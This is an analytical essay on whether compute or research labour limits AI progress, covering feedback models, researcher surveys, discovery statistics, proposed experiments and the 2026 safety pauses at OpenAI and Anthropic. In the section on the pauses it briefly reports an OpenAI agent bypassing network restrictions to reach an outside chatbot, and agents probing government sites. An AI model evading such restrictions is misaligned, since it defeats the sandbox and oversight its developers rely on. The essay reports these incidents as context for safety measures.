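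Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several kinds of curve to the early data and compares how well each predicts later scores, which is a better test than looking at a graph. Three of the four measures it covers showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. DeepMind could run the same test on its own index and publish the result.

### Figures that would make DeepMind's case strong

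To show that compute was the limit, DeepMind would need to publish how much compute it used for experiments each quarter, separately from the compute used for final training runs and for running its agents. It would also need to publish the number of researchers and an estimate of how much useful research the agents add. The index should include unreleased models, with error bars, and date each model by when its training ended, because its release can come months later.

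Suppose these figures showed that AI had raised research labour to five times the level expected from its earlier trend, while experimental compute stayed on trend. If labour and compute have equal weights and software supplies two thirds of progress, the index should rise by 0.18 points a month at σ = 1 and by 0.16 at σ = 0.71. If it kept rising by only 0.1 points a month, that would count against both values of σ and make a much stricter bottleneck look likely.

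Someone could still object that the new labour was all implementation work and the lab was short of judgement. DeepMind could address this by reporting how often agents chose the experiments and how those experiments turned out compared with people's choices. Kavukcuoglu's remarks suggest that the lab now has some of this data.

### Ramez Naam and Benjamin Todd on the public data

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, makes a broader sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but argues that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration, and argues that AI developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace and may need better AI just to maintain it.

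A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress faster. In the simplest model of feedback,

$$g=\frac{g_0}{1-x}$$

Here $g_0$ is the pace of progress without feedback, $g$ is the pace with it, and $x$ is the fraction of each gain that returns as a further gain because better AI does better research. Progress accelerates without limit only if $x$ reaches 1. Naam estimates that $x is between 0.1 and 0.2$, which makes progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast. After that speedup, progress would follow a straight line again, only slightly steeper. Such a small change could easily go unnoticed in public data.

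Cunningham and colleagues' figures put the loop closer to the threshold, which it would reach if it were 1.7 to 5 times as strong. METR's October assessment, which came after Naam's article, implies a similar gap. If AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast and the new pace lasts, $x$ is about 0.4 and the loop would need to be 2.5 times as strong. Naam could still be right that no explosion is coming, but the loop would be much closer to the threshold than he thinks. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data is needed.

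A weak loop is also poor evidence about which input is scarce. The loop could be weak because it is limited by experiments or because new ideas are getting harder to find.

Benjamin Todd examined the public data in May 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. On Anthropic's index, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two months, but an estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index put it on trend. Todd first guessed that the results differed because Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks, but a reader pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic scores. Naam had converted them to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was therefore ahead of Anthropic's own trend and roughly in line with the industry's. METR later found the same pattern, with a smaller acceleration when it included every developer.

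Aggregate revenue can mislead in the other direction. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic had come to make up a larger share of the total.

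Todd thought Mythos was most likely a fluke, Anthropic catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run. He estimated that AI had sped up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. Later data weaken parts of this explanation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration, and the unreleased models it saw made a fluke less likely. Anthropic may still have been catching up, which would also help explain why DeepMind saw no acceleration over the same period.

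### Discoveries outside the labs

If AI labour is speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster in other fields too. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush had AI agents collect dozens of years of public records and looked for changes in slope around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI with them.

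Reports of security flaws in software rose most sharply. The annual rates below assume that the rest of 2026 continues at the same pace.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8x | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11x | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8x | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5x | 1.3% |

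The counts exaggerate how much has changed in practice. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. Attackers can start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is discovered, so that gap may narrow.

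Mathematics has probably sped up too, though it is harder to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics almost doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743. More papers needn't mean more discoveries, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in theorems, tables or figures per paper in the academic literature it examined.

Lists of old problems are a better guide. Mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more full or partial solutions followed by mid-August 2026, two of them by AI. At the old rate, the chance of three or more in that time would be about one in nine, so the count alone is weak evidence of a speed-up. AI also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list. Paul Erdős's problems are being solved more often too, but the rate had already risen in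 2024 for reasons Cunningham and Rush can't explain.

Mathematicians have solved Hilbert's problems and the Millennium Prize problems too rarely for either list to show a trend. METR also quotes Anthropic's account of its result on the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. An employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model.

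Algorithms showed no clear acceleration:

| Series | Recent record |
|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Regular gains since September 2025, five contributions credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun (training an image classifier) | AI cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, not unusual for this contest |
| Hutter Prize (compressing Wikipedia) | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi (commercial optimisation software) | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
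| MIPLIB (a library of optimisation problems) | Largest waves of improvement in 2019–20 |
| Stockfish (chess engine) | About 50 rating points a year, no faster recently |
| Exponent for multiplying large matrices | Down by only 0.0024 since 2010 |

Several of these would not show a recent change. Gurobi's data end before 2026, and the Hutter Prize has too few records to reveal a trend. But Cunningham and Rush find the overall result puzzling, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January that a simple model, at trivial cost, beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried.

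### Fields with cheap and expensive tests

The compute-bound view predicts that AI labour will speed up fields where tests need few resources, and do much less where they need many. If good ideas are the scarce input, and AI can supply them, the resources needed for a test should matter less.

Security and mathematics fit the first prediction. A researcher can check a suspected flaw by attacking a copy of the program, and can check a proof without running an experiment. But most of the algorithm series also have tests that need little compute. A CIFAR-10 run takes about two seconds on one chip, and an improvement to the matrix exponent needs only a proof. Such tests evidently aren't enough to speed up a field, which suggests that AI lacked good ideas in some of those fields, as METR's agents did in the speedrun.

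Differences in effort are another possible explanation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of Mythos credits for finding and fixing security flaws, and nobody has put a comparable sum into compressing Wikipedia. Language models may also be better at some kinds of problem than others, and a field people have worked in for decades may have few improvements left.

The comparison omits the fields most relevant to a compute bottleneck. Cunningham and Rush note that research with a single agreed score generally has cheap tests, so their data can't show what happens when each test costs millions of dollars. Frontier training has tests this expensive, and AI labs keep many of their discoveries secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its Fable 5 model will help outsiders build frontier language models, which could slow public progress without slowing the company's own research.

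Labs have disclosed a few of their own efficiency gains. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. That calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that. DeepMind could make many discoveries like this with AI and still find no overall acceleration.

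## What researchers say holds them back

Several teams have asked AI researchers what holds back their work, because researchers know which of their projects are stuck and what would help. They cited a shortage of talent in 2022 and a shortage of compute in 2024, and by 2026 some said they lacked time to check their AI agents' work. Part of this change is real, but the teams also asked different people different questions.

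### Academics in 2022 and lab staff since

The largest and oldest survey is from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which surveyed AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out. Micah Musser and colleagues reported the results in *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), and Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues analysed the same answers in *Resource Democratization* (2024). Of roughly 31,000 people on the contact lists, 410 completed the survey and 123 answered part of it. Two thirds of those who completed it were academics.

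When asked about the project they considered their most significant in the past five years, 90% of respondents said that "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" had been very or extremely important to its success, and 52% said the same of "large amounts of compute". The wording favours talent, because every project needs skill, including the many that succeed without large amounts of compute. The answers also don't show whether respondents would have preferred more talent or more compute.

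When asked what they would do first if their current project's budget doubled, 52% of respondents said they would hire people, about a fifth said they would buy compute, and a similar share said they would collect or clean data. But the 52% includes both those who wanted researchers and those who wanted programmers, so it doesn't separate a shortage of ideas from a shortage of people to write code. Academics may also have had less reason to spend money on compute, since 82% of them used hardware on their own premises, which is often already paid for.

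Respondents who already used a lot of compute worried more than others about not having enough in future, changed their plans more often for lack of it, and more often put it at the top of their budget. Their work also most resembles a frontier lab's. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people may choose a field partly by how much compute it needs. One respondent deliberately picked projects that a lack of compute or data wouldn't block, and said there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. The 43% who had never rejected a project for lack of compute may therefore include many who had already chosen other work because compute was scarce.

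The same respondents gave compute the most credit for the field's progress. Fifty-nine percent strongly agreed that it had driven AI progress over the past decade, compared with 32% for the growing number of researchers. Respondents could evidently believe that compute drove the field's progress while something else limited their own work.

For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers, four of whom had helped develop large language models. Six stressed that choosing what to work on was extremely important, though they described it as taking little time. All eight said that engineering and debugging took a great deal of time. Three thought compute might hold back automation, because labs might rather use spare chips for experiments and larger models than for running agents.

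Their descriptions of the work have proved more accurate than their forecasts. Only two of the eight expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Little more than two years later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two- to four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. One of Owen's sceptics raised a different objection that still matters. He thought that writing the code for a new idea teaches a researcher which decisions might later explain a strange result. If he is right, a lab that hands over all its implementation work to agents may gradually lose some of its research judgement.

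Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad.

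It is easy to read too much into those counts. Field and colleagues asked what might stop AI from automating research, so a participant who named compute could have meant the chips needed to train such an AI, to run it or to test its ideas. Participants at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Lab staff had watched models improve from the inside, but some participants noted that people who already believe automation is achievable are more likely to join a lab, and that labs have a reason to impress investors.

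### What five researchers expected from 900 times the labour

Researchers asked what holds them back will name whatever is delaying them now. Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on what would delay them if they had a hundred or a thousand times as much labour, which could be something different.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the only interviews that put this question directly. In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine replacing each staff member with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

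Most of the five researchers said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments. One said that experiments were already queuing for compute. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from about 2 to 20 times, and the table compares these with how far each researcher thought labour could stretch the available compute. Each speed-up is for the shortest period of progress the researcher considered, which was three to five years for everyone except researcher 3, whose estimate compressed 60 years of progress into three.

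| Researcher | Overall progress | Experiments without bugs | Experiments at smaller scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.05x |
| 5 | 3x | 1.05x | 1.15x to 1.2x |
| 2 | 3.3x | 1.5x to 2x | more than from fixing bugs |
| 4 | 10x | 2x to 5x | "massively speeds things up" |
| 3 | 20x | 2x to 5x | 10x |

The researchers who thought careful work could save a lot of compute also expected the fastest progress. All five had experience of leading labs, yet they disagreed widely on this question, which also divides Davidson and the sceptics. The pattern is also fragile. Over ten years, researcher 5 expected progress to be five to ten times as fast, and researcher 4 only about three times.

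The production function shows roughly what such estimates imply. Suppose labour and compute have equal weights and software supplies two thirds of progress. With 900 times the labour, overall progress is 3.5 times as fast at σ = 0.71, 7 times at 0.83, 20 times at 1 and about 200 times at 2.58. No researcher's estimate came near 200, so if their intuitions are informative, they are evidence against Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ. The researchers' estimates don't distinguish between the other values, especially because giving compute a two-thirds weight would lower the figure for σ = 1 from 20 to about 7.

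Their intuitions may be weak evidence. The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks and asked which bottlenecks had "prevented it from going even faster", which assumes that some had. They then gave anyone who mentioned compute a list of ways around it, which may have pushed the estimates back up. People who hope for a limit may also find it easier to believe in one, and one interviewee was glad that others expected a compute bottleneck because a software-only singularity "just sounds terrifying".

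### When coding stops being the constraint

Fiona Fung, who manages engineers at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that coding was "no longer the bottleneck", according to *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026). Richmond adds that checking code and monitoring how it runs are now the scarce resources.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found much the same across the company. By August, staff's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and they produced more than people could read. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees had instead begun building tools to keep track of the agents.

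When a tool removes one constraint, researchers start to notice the next one, whether that is compute or ideas. Faster coding lengthens the queue for the cluster if the next constraint is chips, and produces more experiments that weren't worth running if it is research judgement. So when a researcher says that code no longer holds them up but ideas and chips both do, we learn something about the coding tools but very little about whether ideas or chips matter more.

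A shortage of attention complicates the choice between compute and ideas because it is a lack of labour and has little to do with ideas. Better models might relieve it by checking one another's work. A lab could then get much more out of its existing agents without new ideas, provided it had the chips to run what they proposed.

A company's response to a shortage is usually better evidence than what its staff say. Wilmers and colleagues report that the share of junior roles in Anthropic's technical hiring has fallen, and that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise and implementation. So judgement has become scarcer relative to coding. But it may not have become scarcer relative to chips, because Anthropic was also increasing its spending on compute about fourfold a year.

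### Leaders' statements and their interests

Public statements from the leaders of American labs support both views, sometimes within one company. In 2023 *Wired* ran an article headlined "OpenAI's CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over", which Gelles and colleagues cite as a sign that even top labs doubted that more compute was the way forward. By 2025, according to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, OpenAI was regularly complaining that its GPUs were melting. That complaint was about having too little compute to serve customers, though, while the headline was about how to make better models.

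In the Interconnects article, Lambert says he thinks compute is so tight at every top lab that none is likely to give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of chips. He expects labs to spend most of their compute on fairly predictable gains for the next model. But he describes research as messy and intuitive, with people exploring the data and launching large runs on a hunch. A lab could therefore be short of both compute and ideas, if it has many safe improvements waiting for chips but hardly anyone with a hunch worth a large run.

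Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the pieces are in place to automate the engineering that goes into today's AI systems. He thinks models may also become creative enough to replace people in finding new research directions, but only if scaling trends continue. If he is right, a lab short of ideas should buy more chips to train a model that can produce them. A leader who asks for more compute may therefore believe that the main shortage is ideas.

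All these leaders have a commercial interest in what they say. An executive raising money for data centres has as much reason as the Chinese founders to blame a shortage of chips. One with few chips who is recruiting researchers would rather say that ideas matter most. A statement against the speaker's interest would be much more informative, such as a company admitting that its researchers couldn't use all of a huge cluster it had just bought.

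### How well people judge their own work

Researchers can be wrong about what holds them back even when they have nothing to sell. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone asked whether coding still holds them back is probably thinking of their speed, which respondents said had risen much more than the value of their work.

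Anthropic has relied on weak surveys even for safety decisions. Its February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests. Even if all 16 had been picked at random and had agreed, as many as one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed with them.

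In the summary of its original review, published in May, METR also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and pointed out that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

The direction of the bias isn't obvious. A low opinion of the model supported the company's safety case in that survey, while a high opinion made its product look good in the polls where staff reported fourfold and twelvefold gains. Staff may have been honest both times, but neither result is reliable enough to estimate anything to within a factor of two.

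### Questions that would tell us more

Surveys would be better if respondents had to choose between alternatives. For Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure, Redwood Research asks whether the company would be just as happy with no AI at all if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour. That question is harder to answer carelessly than "how much more productive are you?"

The obvious way to compare compute with labour is to ask researchers whether they would rather have twice the research compute or twice as many equally good colleagues. The question should be about the whole lab, because researchers asked about their own project would see new colleagues on the same cluster as competitors for chips.

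On Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, doubling compute should speed up research by 59% and doubling staff by 26%, so most people there should choose compute. If they chose colleagues instead, that would suggest either that the figures are wrong or that OpenAI is having trouble hiring the people it wants. Neither answer would reveal σ. To estimate it, the interviewer would have to ask again, this time supposing that the lab already had a hundred times its present research labour. The table shows how much each doubling would speed up research if labour and compute start with equal weights.

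| σ | Either one doubled today | Compute doubled, with 100 times the labour | Labour doubled, with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 38% | 80% | 9% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2.58 | 47% | 5% | 94% |

Today's choice looks almost the same at all three values, but the imagined choice looks completely different at each. Unfortunately, people are worst placed to say what they would choose in the imagined case, as the spread in answers from Forethought's five researchers suggests.

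Researchers could also be asked to choose between ten engineers who could build any experiment within a day and one colleague whose experiments produced useful results twice as often as their own. Those who chose the colleague would be limited by judgement rather than implementation, and more coding agents wouldn't help them much. If most chose the engineers, Fung's remark about coding would not hold for research as a whole.

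It would also help to ask researchers a specific question, such as "If your share of the cluster doubled tonight, what would you run tomorrow?" Someone who names three experiments that are already coded is waiting for chips. Someone who needs a week to write the code is held up by implementation, and someone who would only repeat old runs at a larger size may be short of ideas. The lab could then compare the answers with its job queue and, a few months later, check whether the experiments researchers were keen to run had taught them anything.

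## Tests that change compute and labour separately

An experiment could give a team a hundred times as much labour, in the form of AI agents, while leaving its supply of chips unchanged. Researchers answering a survey can only imagine having that much labour. The historical record contains no similar case, because labs have added staff and chips together.

Newer data won't necessarily help separate the effects of compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did no research before 2025, which they consider very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Agents now do much of the work, and they run on chips too, so a lab that buys more chips may be adding to both compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu also warn that prices and purchases can affect each other. For instance, if several labs rush to hire researchers, wages go up, and an analyst running a regression can mistake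 the effect for the cause. Randomly assigning labour and compute in an experiment avoids that problem.

### The experiments Ho and Whitfill proposed

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments because their estimates of the returns to research were so uncertain. They suggested measuring how much software progress comes from better data, checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets to compare how much they discover.

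Other teams have since begun to study data and scaling. Patel and Han found that better data had raised efficiency more than better model designs had, at least in small models. Ho and Whitfill thought such a result could make a software-driven intelligence explosion less likely. But Patel and Han's result doesn't show whether the better data came from clever ideas, many test runs or purchased text. To find out, researchers would have to record the hours of work, computing power and outside material that went into each dataset.

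Gundlach and colleagues compared known techniques at several model sizes, but a lab choosing among new ideas needs to know how often small tests reject a good one. Labs normally scale up only the ideas that do well in small tests, so they rarely find out. A better scaling study would rank a few dozen untested ideas in small models, then try all of them in much larger models, including those that had looked useless.

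Assigning compute budgets at random comes closest to testing how well compute and labour substitute for each other, but on its own it measures only how much extra compute helps. To estimate σ, a lab would also have to vary labour by a lot, because doubling either input gives almost the same speed-up whether σ is 0.71 or 2.58.

### A grid of nine kinds of team

A trial with much larger differences could give every team the same recipe for training a small language model and five days to improve it. Each team would get 1, 10 or 100 H100 chips for its experiments, and 1, 10 or 100 AI agents, each with the same allowance of tokens. The organisers would assign teams at random to the nine combinations. The agents would run on separate chips, so that running them doesn't use up the compute meant for experiments. Teams wouldn't see one another's work until the end.

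The organisers then retrain each team's final recipe, test it on text no team has seen, and calculate its compute multiplier. The table gives the effective research effort that the production function predicts for each combination, with equal weights on labour and compute. The three numbers in each cell are for σ = 0.71, 1 and 2.58.

| | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2.4 / 3.2 / 4.6 | 3.9 / 10 / 35 |
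| 10 chips | 2.4 / 3.2 / 4.6 | 10 / 10 / 10 | 24 / 32 / 46 |
| 100 chips | 3.9 / 10 / 35 | 24 / 32 / 46 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

We can measure how much each recipe improved, but we can't measure effort directly, and ten times the effort probably won't produce ten times the improvement. The balanced teams show how improvement relates to effort, because their relative effort is known whatever σ is. A team with 10 chips and 10 agents has ten times the effort of a team with one of each, and a team with 100 of each has a hundred times. If a team with one chip and 100 agents does as well as the team with 10 of each, it also has ten times the effort of the team with one of each.

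The relative weight of labour and compute is also unknown, and earlier it made a single measured speed-up almost useless for estimating σ. In the grid it cancels out. Writing $F(K,L)$ for the effort of a team with $K$ chips and $L$ agents, and $\rho$ for $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$,

$$F(1,100)^{\rho}+F(100,1)^{\rho}=1+100^{\rho}$$

The weights don't appear, so the two most lopsided teams are enough to find σ. Multiplying their efforts together gives a quick check. At σ = 1 the product is exactly 100 for any weights. A smaller product means labour and compute are complements, and a larger one means they are substitutes. With equal weights, the product is about 15 at σ = 0.71 and about 1,260 at σ = 2.58. Giving compute a two-thirds weight changes these only to 17 and 1,080.

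With ten teams in each corner of the grid, this test would separate σ = 0.71 from σ = 1 by about 2.6 standard errors. Separating σ = 0.83 from σ = 1 equally well would take more than 30 teams in each corner. These estimates assume that each tenfold increase in effort improves the score by the same amount, and that the scores of identical teams vary with a standard deviation of half that amount.

That is affordable with agents. At $2 an hour, a chip costs $240 for five days. If an agent costs the same, one team of each kind would cost about $160,000 and ten of each would cost $1.6 million, which is 0.03% of the annual R&D compute spending Denain and Wu reported for OpenAI. With people instead of agents, the labour for one team of each kind would cost about $2 million at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

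A hundred copies of one model may all try the same few changes, much as METR's speedrun agents did. They would then achieve little, and σ would look low, even though the real problem was a lack of different ideas. The organisers should therefore add some teams with a few agents from a much stronger model, and others with human experts.

Time is another limit, because some discoveries build on others and five days may be too short for 100 agents to use what they learn. Running some of the teams for 50 days would show whether extra labour helps more when there is more time for one experiment to lead to the next.

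### Whether small tasks resemble frontier research

The amount of compute the task's experiments need could decide the result in advance. In a trial based on the NanoGPT speedrun, where experiments need very little compute, labour would almost certainly look scarce. At OpenAI, compute accounts for roughly two thirds of research spending. The trial should start from a similar balance of compute and labour, either by using a task whose experiments need more compute or by giving the smallest team fewer agent hours per chip.

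Models that can be trained on 100 chips in a few days are tiny by frontier standards, and Whitfill and Wu mention in a footnote that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. The organisers could check for this by using each final recipe to train a model 100 times as large as any the teams had trained. If the gains found by teams with few chips disappear at that size while those found by teams with many chips remain, careful thought about small experiments is a poor substitute for compute.

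A further variation could test which of Whitfill and Wu's two models is right. Some teams would try to improve an AI model that takes ten times as much compute to train. If experiments must grow with the AI model, these teams will need ten times as many chips to make the same progress. If they do just as well with the original number, total research compute is what matters, which would support the more optimistic of the two estimates of σ. Chan and colleagues regard this as an open question.

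Nobody seems to have published a full grid of this kind. The closest study, by Wang and colleagues, separately varied how much reasoning a model did and whether it was given past results. But its models were predicting the outcomes of experiments, which is only part of making a discovery. Ho and Whitfill admit that the most relevant version, at frontier scale, would need enough compute for a frontier training run. Only a handful of companies could do it, and they would have to divert chips from other uses.

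### What the pauses of 2026 withheld

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a different part of their research for safety reasons. Their staff mostly stayed in place, so the pauses look a little like an experiment that nobody has run, in which compute and labour are changed separately.

| Measure | What the lab withheld | What remained available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of its latest models | Staff, older models and most chips |
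| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November | The pretraining run for its next model | Experiments, agents and most staff |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait for each new frontier model | The newest model's help with capabilities research | Chips, staff and older models |

OpenAI's pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent bypassed network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The dates in the table come from the company's November post "Managing frontier AI risk". According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the pause covered training, evaluation and any inference in which the latest models used tools. Researchers therefore lost their best agents as well as their largest experiments. OpenAI also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one, which would have delayed its work whether compute or ideas limit progress.

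If experiments were the bottleneck, the lab could not make up the eleven days of lost frontier experiments. If ideas were the bottleneck, staff could make up most of the delay by continuing to think and restarting with better plans. Even a clear slowdown would fit both views, because losing the agents would also slow a lab limited by ideas. The slowdown wouldn't be clear anyway, because eleven days of progress on Epoch AI's capability index is about 0.4 points at the recent rate, while the uncertainty in a single model's score can span five points.

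An earlier OpenAI pause could be more informative. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. This is close to withholding large experiments while allowing small ones. Once the large run had taken place, OpenAI could compare its results with what it would have expected from the original plan. A big improvement would suggest that small experiments were enough to find better methods, though the company was using them mainly to check safety. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops, so there may be more cases to study.

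### Anthropic's six-week delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

The delay holds back training compute but may well increase research compute, because the chips reserved for pretraining can run experiments in the meantime. One commenter on the announcement wondered whether Anthropic would simply spend the time and compute on post-training. If experiments limit progress, research should therefore go faster during the delay, whereas if ideas limit it, the pace should change little.

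The size of the effect depends on how many chips the delay frees. In Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. If the same is true at Anthropic and all the freed chips went to experiments, research compute would rise by about 11%. With a two-thirds weight on compute, research would go 7% faster, and the lab would gain about three days of research over six weeks. But a pretraining run concentrates its compute in a short period, so its share could be much larger while it lasts. If the run took half of R&D compute during those six weeks, the gain would be about 25 days.

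Labour may have changed as well. Another commenter says Anthropic moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. 北京商报 reports that after incidents in the summer the company had already transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. If capabilities research now slowed, outsiders couldn't tell whether the missing run or the staff transfers caused it.

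According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low.

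That estimate assumes that research continues during the delay. Better methods found in that time would go into the postponed run, so the lab would make up most of the lost time. The group also expects very rapid automation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that during 2027 AI will probably become so good at research that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones.

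The predicted delay of two to three days comes from a model that already assumes how labour and compute combine, so it can't be evidence for those assumptions. Someone who thought progress depended mainly on large training runs would predict a delay closer to the full six weeks. Even that would be hard to see from outside, because six weeks of progress is only about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, or perhaps three for a lab moving at twice the usual pace.

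### The 14-day wait as a trial of AI labour

Anthropic's waiting period comes closest to changing labour alone. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). During those two weeks, capabilities researchers still have their chips and the previous model.

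A compute-bound lab would hardly notice the difference. Suppose the new model makes research labour in an idea-bound lab 1.5 times as productive as the old one does. With a labour weight of one third and σ = 1, the lab would lose slightly less than two days of research by waiting two weeks for it, or nearly three days with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55.

The delays add up if the lab waits after every new model. Lifland estimates that following the rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already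 in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström's rougher estimate, which assumes six generations of models and no progress during each wait, is 84 days, and he thinks even this is far too little.

The end of the wait is more useful evidence than the total delay, because on day 15 capabilities researchers get better AI labour while their supply of chips stays the same. Anthropic could compare how much these researchers' experiments improve its models in the weeks before and after that day. Safety researchers, who are allowed to use the new model from the first day, would provide a rough comparison group, although they do different work and use far fewer chips.

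A small change would turn this into a randomised trial. Anthropic could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of its capabilities teams on day 15 and to the rest two weeks later, while keeping each team's chip allocation fixed. One trial would change labour too little to determine σ, but repeating it with each new model would show whether the gains from better labour stay similar or shrink as compute becomes the limiting factor.

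OpenAI may have the means to run a similar trial in reverse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can now stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built this control for safety, but something like it could withdraw AI agents from randomly chosen projects for a week while those projects kept their chips.

Some proposed regulations would also change compute and labour at different times. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research with a rule that labs may use only older models for that research. They slightly prefer the cap but would ideally have both. Introducing one several months before the other would be better for measurement.

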